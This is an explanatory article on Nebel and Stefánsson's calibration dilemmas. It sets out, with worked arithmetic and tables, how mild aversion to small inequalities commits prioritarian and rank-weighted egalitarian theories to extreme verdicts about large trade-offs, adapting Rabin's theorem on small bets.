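# Nebel and Stefánsson's calibration dilemmas for prioritarians and egalitarians

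## What problem did Nebel and Stefánsson take from the theory of risk?

The calibration dilemmas are results in the ethics of distribution, the branch of moral philosophy about which distributions of well-being are better than others. They are problems for theories that give extra weight to the worse off. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, the philosophers Jacob Nebel and H. Orri Stefánsson (2022) proved that if leading theories of this kind oppose small inequalities in ways that look reasonable, they must also oppose very large ones from which half of a population would gain enormously while the other half lost rather little. Their first results adapt a theorem about gambling that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000.

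We can measure welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, in years of very happy life. In one distribution, Ann and Bob both have 50 units. In another, Ann has 49.1 and Bob has 51. The second total is 0.1 units higher, but Ann has less than Bob, and many people would prefer the equal distribution. Now suppose everyone in a larger population has 50, and a change would take 8 units from each person in one half and give G units to each person in the other. Most people, including most who care about equality, will think the change is worth making if G is large enough, since a life of 42 very happy years is still good and G can be a hundred or a million. But if someone holds a standard prioritarian theory and would prefer equality in the small choice at every starting level, not only at 50, then no value of G is large enough to justify the change on their view.

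### Between no priority and absolute priority

Utilitarians, in the sense used here, rank distributions by total welfare. They prefer (49.1, 51) to (50, 50) because 100.1 is more than 100. Many philosophers reject utilitarianism because it ignores how welfare is divided between people.

Leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", is the other extreme. It is a rule inspired by John Rawls's work on justice. Under leximin, the better of two distributions is the one that is better for the worst-off person whose welfare differs between them. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 and a million others have 11. Under leximin, it is better to raise the one to 10.01 than to raise the million to 100. Most writers on distribution find this too extreme and have looked for something in between.

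Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Some philosophers and economists had discussed the idea earlier, but it became a major topic with a lecture that the philosopher Derek Parfit gave in Kansas in 1991, printed as Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*. Its usual formal version uses a priority weighting function f, which turns each person's welfare into a moral value. The value of a distribution is then the sum

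f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ).

The function always rises with welfare, so a benefit to anyone counts for something. It is also concave, meaning that its slope flattens as welfare goes up, so the same benefit counts for less when it goes to someone better off. If the function is the square root, for example, nine extra units of welfare add 3 to the moral total when they take a person from 0 to 9, but only 1 when they take a person from 16 to 25.

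The square root ranks (49.1, 51) above (50, 50), with values of about 14.149 and 14.142, so it does not yield the preference for equality between Ann and Bob. With these stakes, it favours equality only when both people start with roughly 4 units or less. The seemingly innocuous preference for (50, 50) therefore already requires much more curvature than a textbook example of prioritarianism has.

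The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) uses formal conditions to place prioritarianism between utilitarianism and leximin. Under the Pigou-Dalton condition, moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that the gap between them shrinks. Utilitarianism fails this condition because the total stays the same. Continuity excludes rankings that flip when people's welfare changes by an arbitrarily small amount. Leximin fails this condition because it ranks (10, 100) above (10, 11) but (9.999, 100) below (10, 11). Prioritarianism satisfies both conditions.

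### Badly off, or worse off than others

Egalitarians also favour the worse off, but for a different reason. In *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, a public lecture on the calibration results, Stefánsson (2021) says that egalitarians think it is bad that people are worse off than others, while prioritarians think it is bad that people are badly off. Parfit had illustrated this contrast with people at high altitudes, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. Prioritarians likewise care about a person's absolute level of welfare, regardless of whether others are better off.

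Part of the appeal of prioritarianism is that it avoids what Parfit called the Levelling Down Objection to egalitarianism. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding the sighted would be an improvement in one way, even though it would help no blind person. Prioritarians see nothing good in it. Few egalitarians would recommend it either, because most also want people to be better off, and moderate egalitarians hold that a loss to some with a gain to nobody always makes things worse overall. But even they must grant that the outcome is better in one way.

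Prioritarianism also differs from egalitarianism in that its ranking of two distributions cannot depend on people whom the choice leaves unaffected. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suppose that leaving four people at 5 is better than moving the first to 10 and the second to 3. For a prioritarian, leaving the first two at 5 must then still be better when the other two are at 80 and 30. Egalitarians can deny this, because the 80 and the 30 change how the first two people compare with everyone else. Nebel and Stefánsson therefore needed a separate theorem for egalitarian theories that weight people by rank.

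### How much priority?

None of this settles how quickly f should flatten. Parfit borrowed an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the city would help the second child, while moving to the suburbs would help the first child more. Parfit set the children's well-being at 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburbs. Utilitarians choose the suburbs, where the total is 34 rather than 30. A prioritarian might choose either, depending on f. Prioritarianism permits both the square root, with which the suburbs win by 8 to about 7.6, and the more sharply curved f(w) = −1/w, with which the city wins narrowly.

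Parfit did not consider this a defect. He thought that large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off, and that to decide how large is enough "we must simply use our judgement". He took the same view of egalitarians who also value total welfare. Such an egalitarian might compare a population in which everyone is at 150 with one in which half are at 200 and half are at some lower level N. Parfit thought that if N is between about 120 and 150, the egalitarian may find it hard to say which is better, and that there is "no principled way" to weigh equality against the total.

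Nebel and Stefánsson accept that this has to be settled by judgement, but they deny that it can be settled one case at a time. A prioritarian uses a single function f to evaluate every distribution. Judgements about Ann and Bob restrict the shape of f, which then determines what the prioritarian must say about whole populations and enormous gains. These further verdicts may not be ones that anybody would have reached by judgement, which is why Rabin's theorem is relevant.

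### Rabin's theorem about small bets

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under risk in economics. On its usual reading, a person assigns a utility to each level of wealth, weights the utilities of a bet's possible results by their probabilities, and takes the bet if the sum is higher than the utility of declining it. The theory explains caution by the curvature of the utility function. If an extra dollar adds less utility the richer a person is, then losing a dollar lowers their utility more than winning one raises it, so they may turn down a bet even if it would make money on average.

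Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, asked how sharply a utility function must curve to explain ordinary caution. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, although the bet pays $5 on average. If an expected-utility maximiser would turn it down at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars. Their refusals imply that the utility of each further gain shrinks so fast that all possible gains together would add less utility than losing $1,000 would take away.

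The result holds even if the person doesn't refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. If they refuse it only while their wealth is below $300,000, then at $290,000 they must still refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $718,190, a bet that hardly anyone would refuse.

Many economists, including Rabin, concluded that the curvature of utility over wealth cannot explain why people are cautious about small bets. A favoured alternative was loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, with both measured from one's current position. Somebody who counts each lost dollar double will refuse to risk $100 to win $110 but will still risk $1,000 to win $5,000, so loss aversion can explain caution about small bets without implying absurd caution about large ones.

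Schechter (2006), in a paper also titled *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports that Cox and Sadiraj defended expected utility by replying that Rabin had found a problem for expected utility of wealth, but not for expected utility of income. The theory's core conditions on choices between risky prospects do not require utility to depend on final wealth. If utility depends instead on the income gained or lost in a bet, then refusing the small bet at a thousand different levels of wealth shows only that the utility curve bends near zero. Rabin's proof does not apply, because the refusals provide no information about the curve further out.

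That seems a fair reply on behalf of expected utility, but it is of little use to a prioritarian. The function f applies to how well off a person is, which is the counterpart of final wealth. A theorist could copy loss aversion or the income model by applying f to gains and losses from some starting point instead. But the ranking of two distributions would then depend on where people happened to start, and the theorist would have to give up the idea that absolute levels are what matter, which was the point of Parfit's analogy with altitude.

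### From gambles to people

The translation is short. Equally likely outcomes for one person become different people, and the utility of wealth becomes the moral value of welfare. Someone with wealth W refuses Rabin's small bet when

u(W) + u(W) > u(W − 100) + u(W + 110),

and a prioritarian prefers equality between Ann and Bob when

f(w) + f(w) > f(w − 0.9) + f(w + 1).

The two inequalities have the same form and similar proportions, 100 to 110 in the first and 0.9 to 1 in the second. Any theorem about a concave u that satisfies the first also applies to a concave f that satisfies the second. Because prioritarians add up values person by person, whatever holds for Ann and Bob also holds for a population of any size in which half the people are in Ann's position and half are in Bob's.

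No one in the distributive cases faces a gamble. Ann has 49.1 and Bob has 51, both for certain, and the question is which distribution is better. The relevant attitude is therefore toward inequality between people. It need not match a person's attitude to risk, since a reckless gambler may be a convinced prioritarian and a person who insures everything may be a utilitarian.

Nebel and Stefánsson also use a different kind of evidence from Rabin's. Rabin starts from the way people behave. They refuse small bets but not enormous ones, so a theory on which refusing the first means refusing the second gets their behaviour wrong. Nebel and Stefánsson rely on judgements about what is reasonable, which a prioritarian can revise in a way that an economist cannot revise data. They therefore present a dilemma and do not claim to have refuted anyone. Their units are also less familiar, because everyone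 has some sense of what $1,000 is worth, whereas a unit of welfare has to be stipulated, for example as the year of very happy life that they invite readers to assume.

### The paper and its forerunners

Nebel and Stefánsson submitted the paper to the journal *Economics and Philosophy* in July 2020. Stefánsson presented the results in June 2021 as the Parfit Memorial Lecture of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and ran the argument in the opposite direction, from large stakes to small. Stefánsson imagined a generation that could give up less than a tenth of its welfare to bring a later generation of the same size an unlimited gain. Most people would call that an improvement, at least if the first generation is well off. But if a prioritarian of the type discussed in the lecture agrees, they can no longer prefer Ann and Bob both earning £20,000 a year to one earning £20,200 and the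 other £19,820 (assuming that welfare rises in step with income). The institute published Nebel and Stefánsson's working paper in August 2021, and the journal published the final version online in February 2022 and in print in 2023.

Nebel and Stefánsson credit results in a similar spirit to Bertil Tungodden and Peter Vallentyne in 2005, the same two with Marc Fleurbaey in 2009, and Theron Pummer in a 2013 dissertation. The 2009 paper, *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, starts from two modest demands. The first is that a gain to a worst-off person should outweigh a sufficiently small loss to each of the best off, however many of them there are. The second is that large enough gains to everyone else should outweigh a small enough loss to one person. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne proved that no ranking can meet both demands given some standard conditions,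 including that betterness is never circular and that copying every person the same number of times doesn't change the ranking.

Their example starts with 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200. Suppose that, by the first demand, it is an improvement to raise one person from 0 to 3 and take one unit from each of the 400. Doing this once for each of the 100 leaves 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100. Since every step was an improvement, the starting point cannot be better than the end. But by the second demand, in a population of five, one person at 0 and four at 200 is better than one at 3 and four at 100. Copying everyone in both five-person populations a hundred times gives the original starting and final populations, now with the starting one ranked better.

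Here too, small judgements that each look harmless add up to a large one that does not. But Fleurbaey and colleagues object that prioritarianism gives the worst off too little protection, because trivial benefits to enough very well-off people can outweigh a serious benefit to someone in poverty. Nebel and Stefánsson object that it gives the worst off too much. Both objections can hold for the same function f, because the first concerns how many people gain and the second concerns how much each person gains. If f flattens fast enough, no gain to one person, however large, can make up for another person's loss of 8 units, but tiny gains to enough people still can.

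## How does mild aversion to small inequalities commit a prioritarian to extreme verdicts?

The proof uses only two facts about the priority weighting function f, that it rises and that it never curves upward. Strict prioritarians think that f gets flatter throughout, but the argument also covers weak prioritarianism, Nebel and Stefánsson's name for the wider family that allows f to have straight stretches. This family includes utilitarianism, for which f is straight throughout. Utilitarians avoid the problem because they never have the small-stakes preference from which the proof starts.

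### When each unit is worth less than half the last

Suppose a prioritarian prefers (w, w) to (w − 0.5, w + 1) at every level w. This is a stronger aversion to inequality than the one about Ann and Bob, but it makes the arithmetic easy. In terms of f, it means that

f(w + 1) − f(w) < f(w) − f(w − 0.5).

The unit just above w adds less moral value than the half-unit just below w. Since f never curves upward, that half-unit adds at most half the value of the whole unit from w − 1 to w. So the unit above w adds less than half the value of the unit below it.

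The same reasoning applies at w + 1, at w + 2 and so on. If the unit just below w is worth D, the units above it are worth less than D/2, D/4, D/8 and so on, which add up to less than D however many there are. So no gain above w, however large, can outweigh the loss of the unit just below it. In Nebel and Stefánsson's example, which starts at 100, the unit from 149 to 150 is worth less than one part in 560 trillion of the unit from 100 to 101.

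Below w, units are instead worth increasingly more, exceeding 2D, 4D and so on, so 8 lost units are together worth more than 255D. The losers can therefore be a small minority. In one of Nebel and Stefánsson's examples, the prioritarian must oppose a change in which one person in a hundred loses 8 units, no matter how much each of the other 99 gains.

### When each unit is worth a tenth less than the last

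For Ann and Bob the loss is 0.9 and the gain is 1. The same two steps show that each unit is worth less than nine-tenths as much as the one below it. These reductions compound, so a unit is worth less than 1/190 as much as the one 50 units below it.

In general, let the small loss be l and the small gain g, and write r for l/g. Each stretch of welfare of length g is worth less than r times the stretch below it. If the stretch just below w is worth D, then all gains above w together are worth less than

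D(r + r² + r³ + …) = Dr/(1 − r),

while a loss of k stretches costs at least

D(1 + 1/r + … + 1/rᵏ⁻¹) = Dr(1/rᵏ − 1)/(1 − r).

The second amount is at least as large as the first once 1/rᵏ reaches 2, or in other words once

(g/l)ᵏ ≥ 2.

So a loss outweighs every possible gain if it is large enough for the value of a stretch to double on the way down. With g = 1, the smallest whole number k that meets the condition is 1 for l = 0.5, 3 for l = 0.75, 7 for l = 0.9, 14 for l = 0.95 and 69 for l = 0.99. These values are consistent with Nebel and Stefánsson's table, where for l = 0.9 a loss of 6 units must outweigh a gain of 20, and a loss of 8 must outweigh any gain. For l = 0.99, a loss of 50 must outweigh a gain of 105, and a loss of 75 must outweigh any gain.

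Since k depends only on the ratio of l to g, shrinking both proportionally makes the result more extreme. Someone who would refuse a gain of 0.1 that came with a loss of 0.09, at every level of well-being, must accept that a loss of 0.7 outweighs any gain.

One example is the exponential function f(w) = −e^(−aw), where the positive number a sets how fast f flattens. A prioritarian with this function prefers equality between Ann and Bob whenever e^(0.9a) + e^(−a) is more than 2, which requires a to exceed about 0.111. Because f stays below 0, gains from w can never add more than e^(−aw). A loss of L lowers f by e^(−aw)(e^(aL) − 1), which equals that limit when e^(aL) = 2. At a = 0.111 this happens at a loss of about 6.2 units, slightly less than the 7 that the general argument guarantees for every function. With the same a, an extra happy year for someone with 50 counts more than 250 times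 as much as one for someone with 100.

### What if priority stops at a high level?

Prioritarians can most obviously resist the argument by denying that the preference holds at every level. They favour the worse off because of how badly off they are, and a person with 1,000 very happy years is not badly off. They could make f curved below some level and straight above it, as in one version of the view that priority matters only until people have enough. Since a rising straight line has no upper limit, a large enough gain can then outweigh any loss.

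Nebel and Stefánsson anticipate this and suppose that the small-stakes preference holds only for w up to 100. Everyone starts at 75, and a change would take something from half the population and give something to the other half. Their figures for the largest gain that the prioritarian must still turn down include these, with one column for each value of l:

| Loss to each person in one half | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
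|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 13 | 80 | 42,491 | 17 billion |
| 20 | 25 | 101 | 902 | 1.67 million | 70 trillion |
| 50 | 80 | 837 | 26,784 | 9.39 billion | 7.56 × 10²² |

With l = 0.75, an outcome with everyone at 75 must be better than one with half the people at 55 and half at about 1.67 million. From 75 to just past 100, the value of a unit shrinks by more than a quarter 26 times in a row, so each unit above 100 is worth less than 1/1,770 of the unit just below 75. The 20 units that each person at 55 loses are together worth more than 940 times the unit just below 75, so it takes about 1.67 million units above 100 to make up for them.

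The verdicts in the column for l = 0.99 seem tolerable, as Nebel and Stefánsson more or less concede. It is hardly extreme to refuse to take 20 units from one person to give 25 to another. Even for l = 0.9, many prioritarians could accept refusing a loss of 8 for a gain of 80, though probably fewer could accept refusing a loss of 20 for a gain of 902. But l = 0.99 also leads to an extreme verdict if the preference holds for all levels up to 3,000. Everyone being at 500 must then be better than half being at 400 and half at about 6 trillion.

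A lower cut-off helps the prioritarian more. If the preference with l = 0.9 stopped at 75, where everyone starts, the prioritarian would have to turn down gains of only about 13 for a loss of 8. But if everyone starts at 50, they are again 25 units below the cut-off, and the figures in the table apply again. A referee for the journal suggested dropping the preference at the bottom instead, arguing that when everybody is very poorly off, helping the slightly better off is nearly as urgent as helping the worst off. Nebel and Stefánsson reply that this is an odd claim for a prioritarian to make, and that a preference holding from 10 to 110 gives the same figures for people who start at 85.

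### Arbitrary units, and a theorem about percentages

A sceptic may object that welfare has no natural unit, so perhaps 0.9 seems small and 1.67 million large only because of the scale chosen. Nebel and Stefánsson reply that they would judge the trade-offs the same way on any plausible measure. They also turn the objection into a second theorem, which they consider more forceful than the first.

If only proportions matter, multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number should never change which distribution is better (a condition called ratio-scale invariance). Adler and Treich (2015) defend this condition in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* by imagining two measures that represent the same levels, differences and ratios of welfare. If the ranking of distributions changed with the measure used, it would have to depend on some further fact about welfare, and it is hard to see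 what that could be.

Among prioritarian views, the Atkinson family satisfies the condition. It takes its name from the economist Anthony Atkinson and uses

f(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

or log w when γ = 1. The parameter γ is a positive number that sets the degree of priority. If one person is K times as well off as another, a small benefit to the worse-off person counts K^γ times as much. The square root corresponds to γ = ½ and −1/w to γ = 2. Percentages of welfare make sense only if welfare has a zero point, which the theorist has to choose, and the function cannot handle lives below it. Adler and Treich suggest setting zero at or below the worst life under consideration, because as a person's welfare approaches zero, their priority over anyone better off grows without limit.

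Given ratio-scale invariance, we need to assume the small-stakes preference at only one level, because it then holds at all the others. Someone who prefers (100, 100) to (99.5, 101) must also prefer (50, 50) to (49.75, 50.5), and (1, 1) to (0.995, 1.01). The rest of the proof is the same as before, but with steps of 1% instead of one unit. In this example, each step up is worth less than about 0.505 times as much as the step before, so a loss of two steps, or just under 2%, outweighs every possible gain.

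In Nebel and Stefánsson's table, a prioritarian who refuses to give one person a 1% gain in welfare when another would lose 0.5% must hold that a 2% loss to one person outweighs any gain to another. If they refuse when the loss is 0.75%, a 4% loss must outweigh any gain. At 0.9% the figure is 8%, and at 0.95% it is 20%. The implications look sensible only at 0.99%, where one person's loss of half their welfare must outweigh another's gain of 97%, but not a gain of much more than that. Nebel and Stefánsson don't think a prioritarian can be satisfied with this result, since refusing at 0.95% seems no less reasonable. They add that even at 0.99%, a near-total loss must outweigh any gain. If Ann and Bob both have lives barely above zero, such a loss hardly changes Ann's life, while the gain could make Bob's wonderful.

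For an Atkinson prioritarian, the original preference for (50, 50) over (49.1, 51) is enough by itself to lead to extreme verdicts. It requires γ to be above about 5.5, and at that value a loss of just over 7 units from 50 outweighs any gain.

The two-generation example in Stefánsson's lecture also applies this theorem. In the formal version, the earlier generation's sacrifice is 8%. The incomes of £19,820 and £20,200 are 0.9% below and 1% above £20,000. (The transcript gives the loss as 0.1% at one point, which must be a slip.) An Atkinson prioritarian who thinks the sacrifice worthwhile at even one starting level cannot prefer equality in the small choice at any level.

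### How modest is the small preference?

The theorems are secure, so their force against prioritarianism depends largely on whether the small-stakes preference is as mild as it looks. We can check this with the Atkinson function. Suppose two people are equally well off, and a policy would give one a 1% gain and the other a proportional loss of l. An Atkinson prioritarian rejects the policy only if γ exceeds the value above 1 at which (1 − l)^(1−γ) + 1.01^(1−γ) equals 2. The last column converts this value into the weight on a small benefit to one person relative to the same benefit to someone twice as well off.

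| Cost at which they refuse a 1% gain | γ must exceed about | Weight at half the welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99% | 1.01 | 2 |
| 0.95% | 5.3 | 38 |
| 0.9% | 11.1 | 2,200 |
| 0.75% | 33 | 9 billion |
| 0.5% | 96 | 10²⁹ |

Hardly anyone would choose a degree of priority of γ = 2,200, let alone 9 billion. A prioritarian with γ = 2 gives four times as much weight to benefits for someone half as well off, which seems a serious commitment to the worse off, but treats small gains and losses almost as a utilitarian would. They refuse a 1% gain to one person only if someone else would lose more than about 0.98%. Prioritarians can fairly reply that the aversion to small inequalities was never moderate and that they should not have accepted it. But it did look moderate before anyone did the arithmetic, and those who give it up lose a judgement that made their view attractive.

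Adler and Norheim (2022) introduce *Prioritarianism in Practice*, a volume of applied work that mostly uses the Atkinson and exponential functions. They consider it a strength that prioritarians can choose whatever degree of priority they judge reasonable, but the same γ must then apply to both small and large cases.

Health economists have tried to estimate the parameter from surveys, with health in place of welfare. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 244 members of the public online and found a median γ of 10.95, just short of the 11.1 in the table. A US survey, *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, found a median of 9.1. At current levels of health, the US figure implies that a health gain in the poorest fifth of the population has about seven times the weight of one in the richest fifth.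 With γ = 9.1, a gap in health of only about 24% is enough to produce this seemingly moderate weighting. If one person had twice the health of another, a gain to the less healthy person would have more than 500 times the weight. Between two equally healthy people, a loss of about 8% of one person's health would outweigh any gain to the other.

Both surveys also estimated the parameter a of the exponential function. The English median of 0.15 is above the 0.111 needed to refuse a gain of one healthy year when it comes with a loss of 0.9. It also implies that a loss of about 4.6 healthy years outweighs any gain. So Nebel and Stefánsson's premise is at least close to what some people's answers imply.

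The estimates are unreliable, however. *E‐learning and health inequality aversion* (Cookson, Ali and colleagues, 2018) reports that people can find such questions hard to understand, and that on one standard type many respondents, sometimes a majority, seem to give exclusive priority to reducing inequality. A systematic review, *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, found wide variation between studies. There is also evidence against broad support for the small-stakes preference. According to Adler and Norheim, a review of surveys and experiments in their volume found no broad support even for the Pigou-Dalton condition, which is weaker because it concerns transfers that leave the total unchanged.

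### Could moral value have a limit?

Whenever γ is above 1, the Atkinson function approaches a ceiling but never reaches it. A prioritarian might therefore defend the extreme verdicts by saying that the moral value of a person's welfare is limited, so that even an infinite gain in welfare adds only a finite amount of moral value.

Nebel and Stefánsson doubt that there is a good explanation for such a limit. They also think an explanation would not help, because they find it extreme that so small a loss can outweigh an unlimited gain. Comparing two values of γ supports this second point. With γ = 2, moral value also has a limit, but a person must lose half their welfare before the loss outweighs any gain, however large, to someone who started at the same welfare level. With γ = 11.1, a loss of about 6.6% is enough. They add that, in any case, it would be instructive to learn that moderate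 aversion to small inequalities commits an Atkinson prioritarian to a limit on moral value.

Ratio-scale invariance makes the defence harder still, because the percentages are the same at every level of wellbeing. The Atkinson prioritarian must therefore apply them even to two people whose lives are barely worth living. If one of those lives became 8% worse, no improvement in the other, however large, could make up for it. A limit may sound natural for people whose lives are already marvellous, since further gains might hardly matter to them, but the same limit applies here.

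## Do egalitarian theories escape the problem?

The prioritarian proof relies on the curvature of a single function f, whose value for each person does not depend on how well off others are. Egalitarians care how people compare with one another, so their aversion to small inequalities need not come from such a function. Nebel and Stefánsson test whether this difference lets egalitarians avoid the problem, using the generalized Gini family, which they also call weak egalitarianism. This family is perhaps the most widely endorsed group of egalitarian theories.

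### Weights for ranks

To evaluate a distribution with one of these theories, we rank people by welfare, multiply each person's welfare by a weight that depends only on their rank, and add up the results. The weights are positive, and a worse-off person never gets a smaller weight than a better-off person. If all the weights are equal, the theory is utilitarianism.

In *Relative Priority* (2023), Lara Buchak gives an example with weights of 5 for the worst-off person, 3 for the middle one and 1 for the best off. If Bob has 100, Ann has 200 and Cecil has 300, the value is 5 × 100 + 3 × 200 + 1 × 300 = 1,400. If all three have 200, it is 1,800. The total welfare is 600 in both cases, but the equal distribution is better.

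With such weights, the better option for two people can depend on the welfare of a third person whom the choice does not affect. Suppose Ann and Bob could have welfare levels of 125 and 200, or 100 and 300. If Cecil has 150, the first option is better, with a weighted total of 1,275 rather than 1,250. If Cecil has 0, Ann is no longer the worst off, so her welfare counts for less and the second option is better, with a total of 600 rather than 575. A prioritarian has to rank the two options the same way in both cases.

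Buchak calls her view relative prioritarianism rather than egalitarianism, because she does not think inequality is bad in itself. On her view, the welfare of the worse off counts for more in how good things are overall. The calibration results concern only how a theory ranks distributions, so they apply to her view whatever we call it.

### What the prioritarian theorem shows about rank weights

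Buchak also has a parallel theory of risk, which she thinks avoids Rabin's problem. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she lets people give the better result of a gamble less weight than its probability. Someone who values every dollar equally might give the better side of a coin toss a weight of ¼, so that an even chance of $0 or $100 is worth $25 to them. They will refuse to risk $100 to win $110 but will risk $1,000 to win anything above $3,000. Their caution comes from the weights, so it doesn't require a sharply curved utility function.

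Rank weights let an egalitarian avoid the prioritarian's extreme conclusion in the case of Ann and Bob. Suppose an egalitarian prefers (w, w) to (w − 0.5, w + 1) at every level w. The worse-off person's weight must then be more than twice the better-off person's. If it is only slightly more than twice, the egalitarian will accept a loss of 8 units to one person for a gain of 17 to the other. For a prioritarian with the same small-stakes preference, a loss of even one unit to one person outweighs any gain to the other.

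The exchange rate stays the same whether the stakes are hours or decades of happy life. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt questions the corresponding feature of Buchak's theory of risk. He asks why a rational person should give the two sides of a gamble the same weights whether it might bring $100 or end in slow death by torture. An egalitarian might likewise want to be more averse to large inequalities than to small ones. But the constant rate stops a mild attitude at small stakes from becoming an extreme one at large stakes, at least between two people.

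Economists had already found that giving up expected utility is often not enough to avoid Rabin's problem. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to many alternatives to expected utility. In an earlier version, Safra and Segal (2006) noted that theories with rank-dependent weights can combine strong caution about small gambles with sensible attitudes to large ones. To extend the problem to these theories, they had to consider people who refuse a small gamble while already facing other risks.

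For Ann and Bob, everyone else's welfare corresponds to those other risks, so Nebel and Stefánsson place the pair in a larger population. Their premise changes the welfare of only two people at a time. The distributive form of Safra and Segal's premise would change everyone's welfare at once, and no generalized Gini theory could satisfy it over a wide enough range of welfare levels.

### A theorem about neighbouring ranks

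Take two people who are next to each other in the ranking and have the same welfare. A change would give one of them g units and take l from the other, without moving either past anyone else. Everyone else's contribution stays the same, so an egalitarian of this type prefers to leave the two equal only if

l × (weight of the worse-off rank) > g × (weight of the better-off rank).

The worse-off rank must therefore have more than g/l times the weight of the rank above it. If the loss l is 0.9 and the gain g is 1, it must have more than about 11% extra weight.

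Now suppose the egalitarian has such a preference for every pair of neighbouring ranks. The factors multiply, so a person k places further down has more than (g/l)ᵏ times the weight. If the worse-off half of a population of n people lose L each and the other half gain G each, we can match every loser with the gainer n/2 places above them. Each loser has more than (g/l)^(n/2) times the weight of their match, so the egalitarian must prefer equality for every gain up to

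G = L × (g/l)^(n/2).

With 10,000 people, a small loss of 0.9 and a large loss of 2, this is about 1.23 × 10²²⁹. The next table applies the formula to populations of different sizes. It shows the largest gain that the egalitarian must refuse when each person in one half of the population loses 2 units. The small gain is always 1, and the last row matches Nebel and Stefánsson's figures.

| Number of people | l = 0.99 | l = 0.95 | l = 0.9 |
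|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 26 | 388 |
| 1,000 | 304 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10¹¹¹ | 1.2 × 10²²⁹ |

Unlike the prioritarian, the egalitarian can always find some gain large enough to justify the loss. But because G is proportional to L, making the loss smaller hardly helps. If half of the 10,000 people each lost a millionth of a happy year, or about half a minute, the egalitarian would still have to refuse a gain of 6 × 10²²² years for each of the others.

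Nebel and Stefánsson think this dilemma is even more forceful than the one for prioritarians. Its verdicts are absurd even for l = 0.99, where many of the verdicts for prioritarians were tolerable. Its premise is also weaker in one respect, because it requires the small-stakes preference only once for each pair of ranks, at some welfare level and with some distribution among everyone else, rather than over a wide range of welfare levels, as the prioritarian dilemma does.

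### Equality only among the worst off

An egalitarian might reply that they don't mind a small inequality between the two best-off people in the world. So suppose they have the preference only for neighbours in the bottom tenth of the 10,000 people. The other 9,000 could then all have the same weight, as long as it is no higher than that of the best-off person in the bottom tenth. But the weights still compound over 999 steps within the bottom tenth.

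If everyone in one tenth of the population would lose 2 units, the egalitarian must refuse a gain to each of the other 9,000 of

- 509 units, for l = 0.99
- about 8 × 10¹⁹ units, for l = 0.95
- about 1.14 × 10⁴³ units, for l = 0.9.

Even the first figure is hard to accept, since nine people would gain 509 very happy years for each person who lost two. The problem gets worse still with larger populations. With a billion people and l = 0.9, the egalitarian could restrict the preference to the worst-off 10,000, or one person in 100,000. They would still have to refuse a gain of 6.76 × 10⁴⁴⁹ units for everyone else if 10,000 people would each lose 2 units.

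### Should neighbours differ so much in weight?

The standard Gini, the best-known member of the family, avoids all of this. Its weights are the odd numbers, starting with 1 for the best-off person, 3 for the next and 5 for the one after. In any even-sized population, the worse-off half therefore has three times the total weight of the better-off half. By the standard Gini, a change that takes 2 units from each person in the worse-off half is an improvement if it gives each person in the better-off half more than 6, which seems quite reasonable.

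It can do so because neighbouring weights become almost equal further down the ranking. The tenth and eleventh best-off people have weights of 19 and 21, and 19/21 is more than 0.9. From there down, the theory no longer favours equality when the worse-off neighbour would lose 0.9 and the better-off one would gain 1. For a loss of 0.95, the same is true from the twentieth person down, and for 0.99, from the hundredth. Nebel and Stefánsson find it strange to care so much more about inequality between the two best-off people than between neighbours lower down. They point out that the ratio between the top two weights is 3 whether or not there is anyone below, which counts against the possible reply that a gap at the top gives everyone below more to complain about.

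Egalitarians can better defend the standard Gini by holding that people's weights should depend on their percentile, not on how many individuals are above them. Buchak states one version of her view this way, using a function that gives the importance of the best-off share p of the population. If the function is p², the best-off third has an importance of 1/9, the best-off two-thirds 4/9 and the whole population 1. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the best-off, middle and worst-off thirds weights in the proportions 1 : 3 : 5, as in the standard Gini.

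If we replace each of the three people with 1,000 copies, the total weights of the three groups should keep the same proportions, since copying everyone equally should not change which distribution is better. But each group's weight is now divided among 1,000 people, and unless the weights jump suddenly somewhere, neighbours in the ranking must have nearly equal weights. Neighbours are ten percentiles apart in a population of ten but a hundredth of a percentile apart in a population of 10,000, and it is not obvious why so small a difference in position should make an 11% difference in weight.

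The theorem's premise conflicts with any fixed set of percentile weights once the population is large enough. In a population of 10,000, even l = 0.99 requires the worse-off half to have more than 6 × 10²¹ times the weight of the better-off half. With percentile weights, this ratio is the same in every population, and for the standard Gini it is 3.

An egalitarian who uses percentiles can still oppose small inequalities between large groups. They might prefer equality between two neighbouring tenths of the population to a loss of 0.9 for each person in one tenth and a gain of 1 for each person in the other. If they have this preference for every pair of neighbouring tenths, the factor of 10/9 compounds over ten groups rather than thousands of individuals, so the first row of the table applies to a population of any size. A loss of 2 to half the people need not outweigh a gain much larger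 than 3.4 to the other half.

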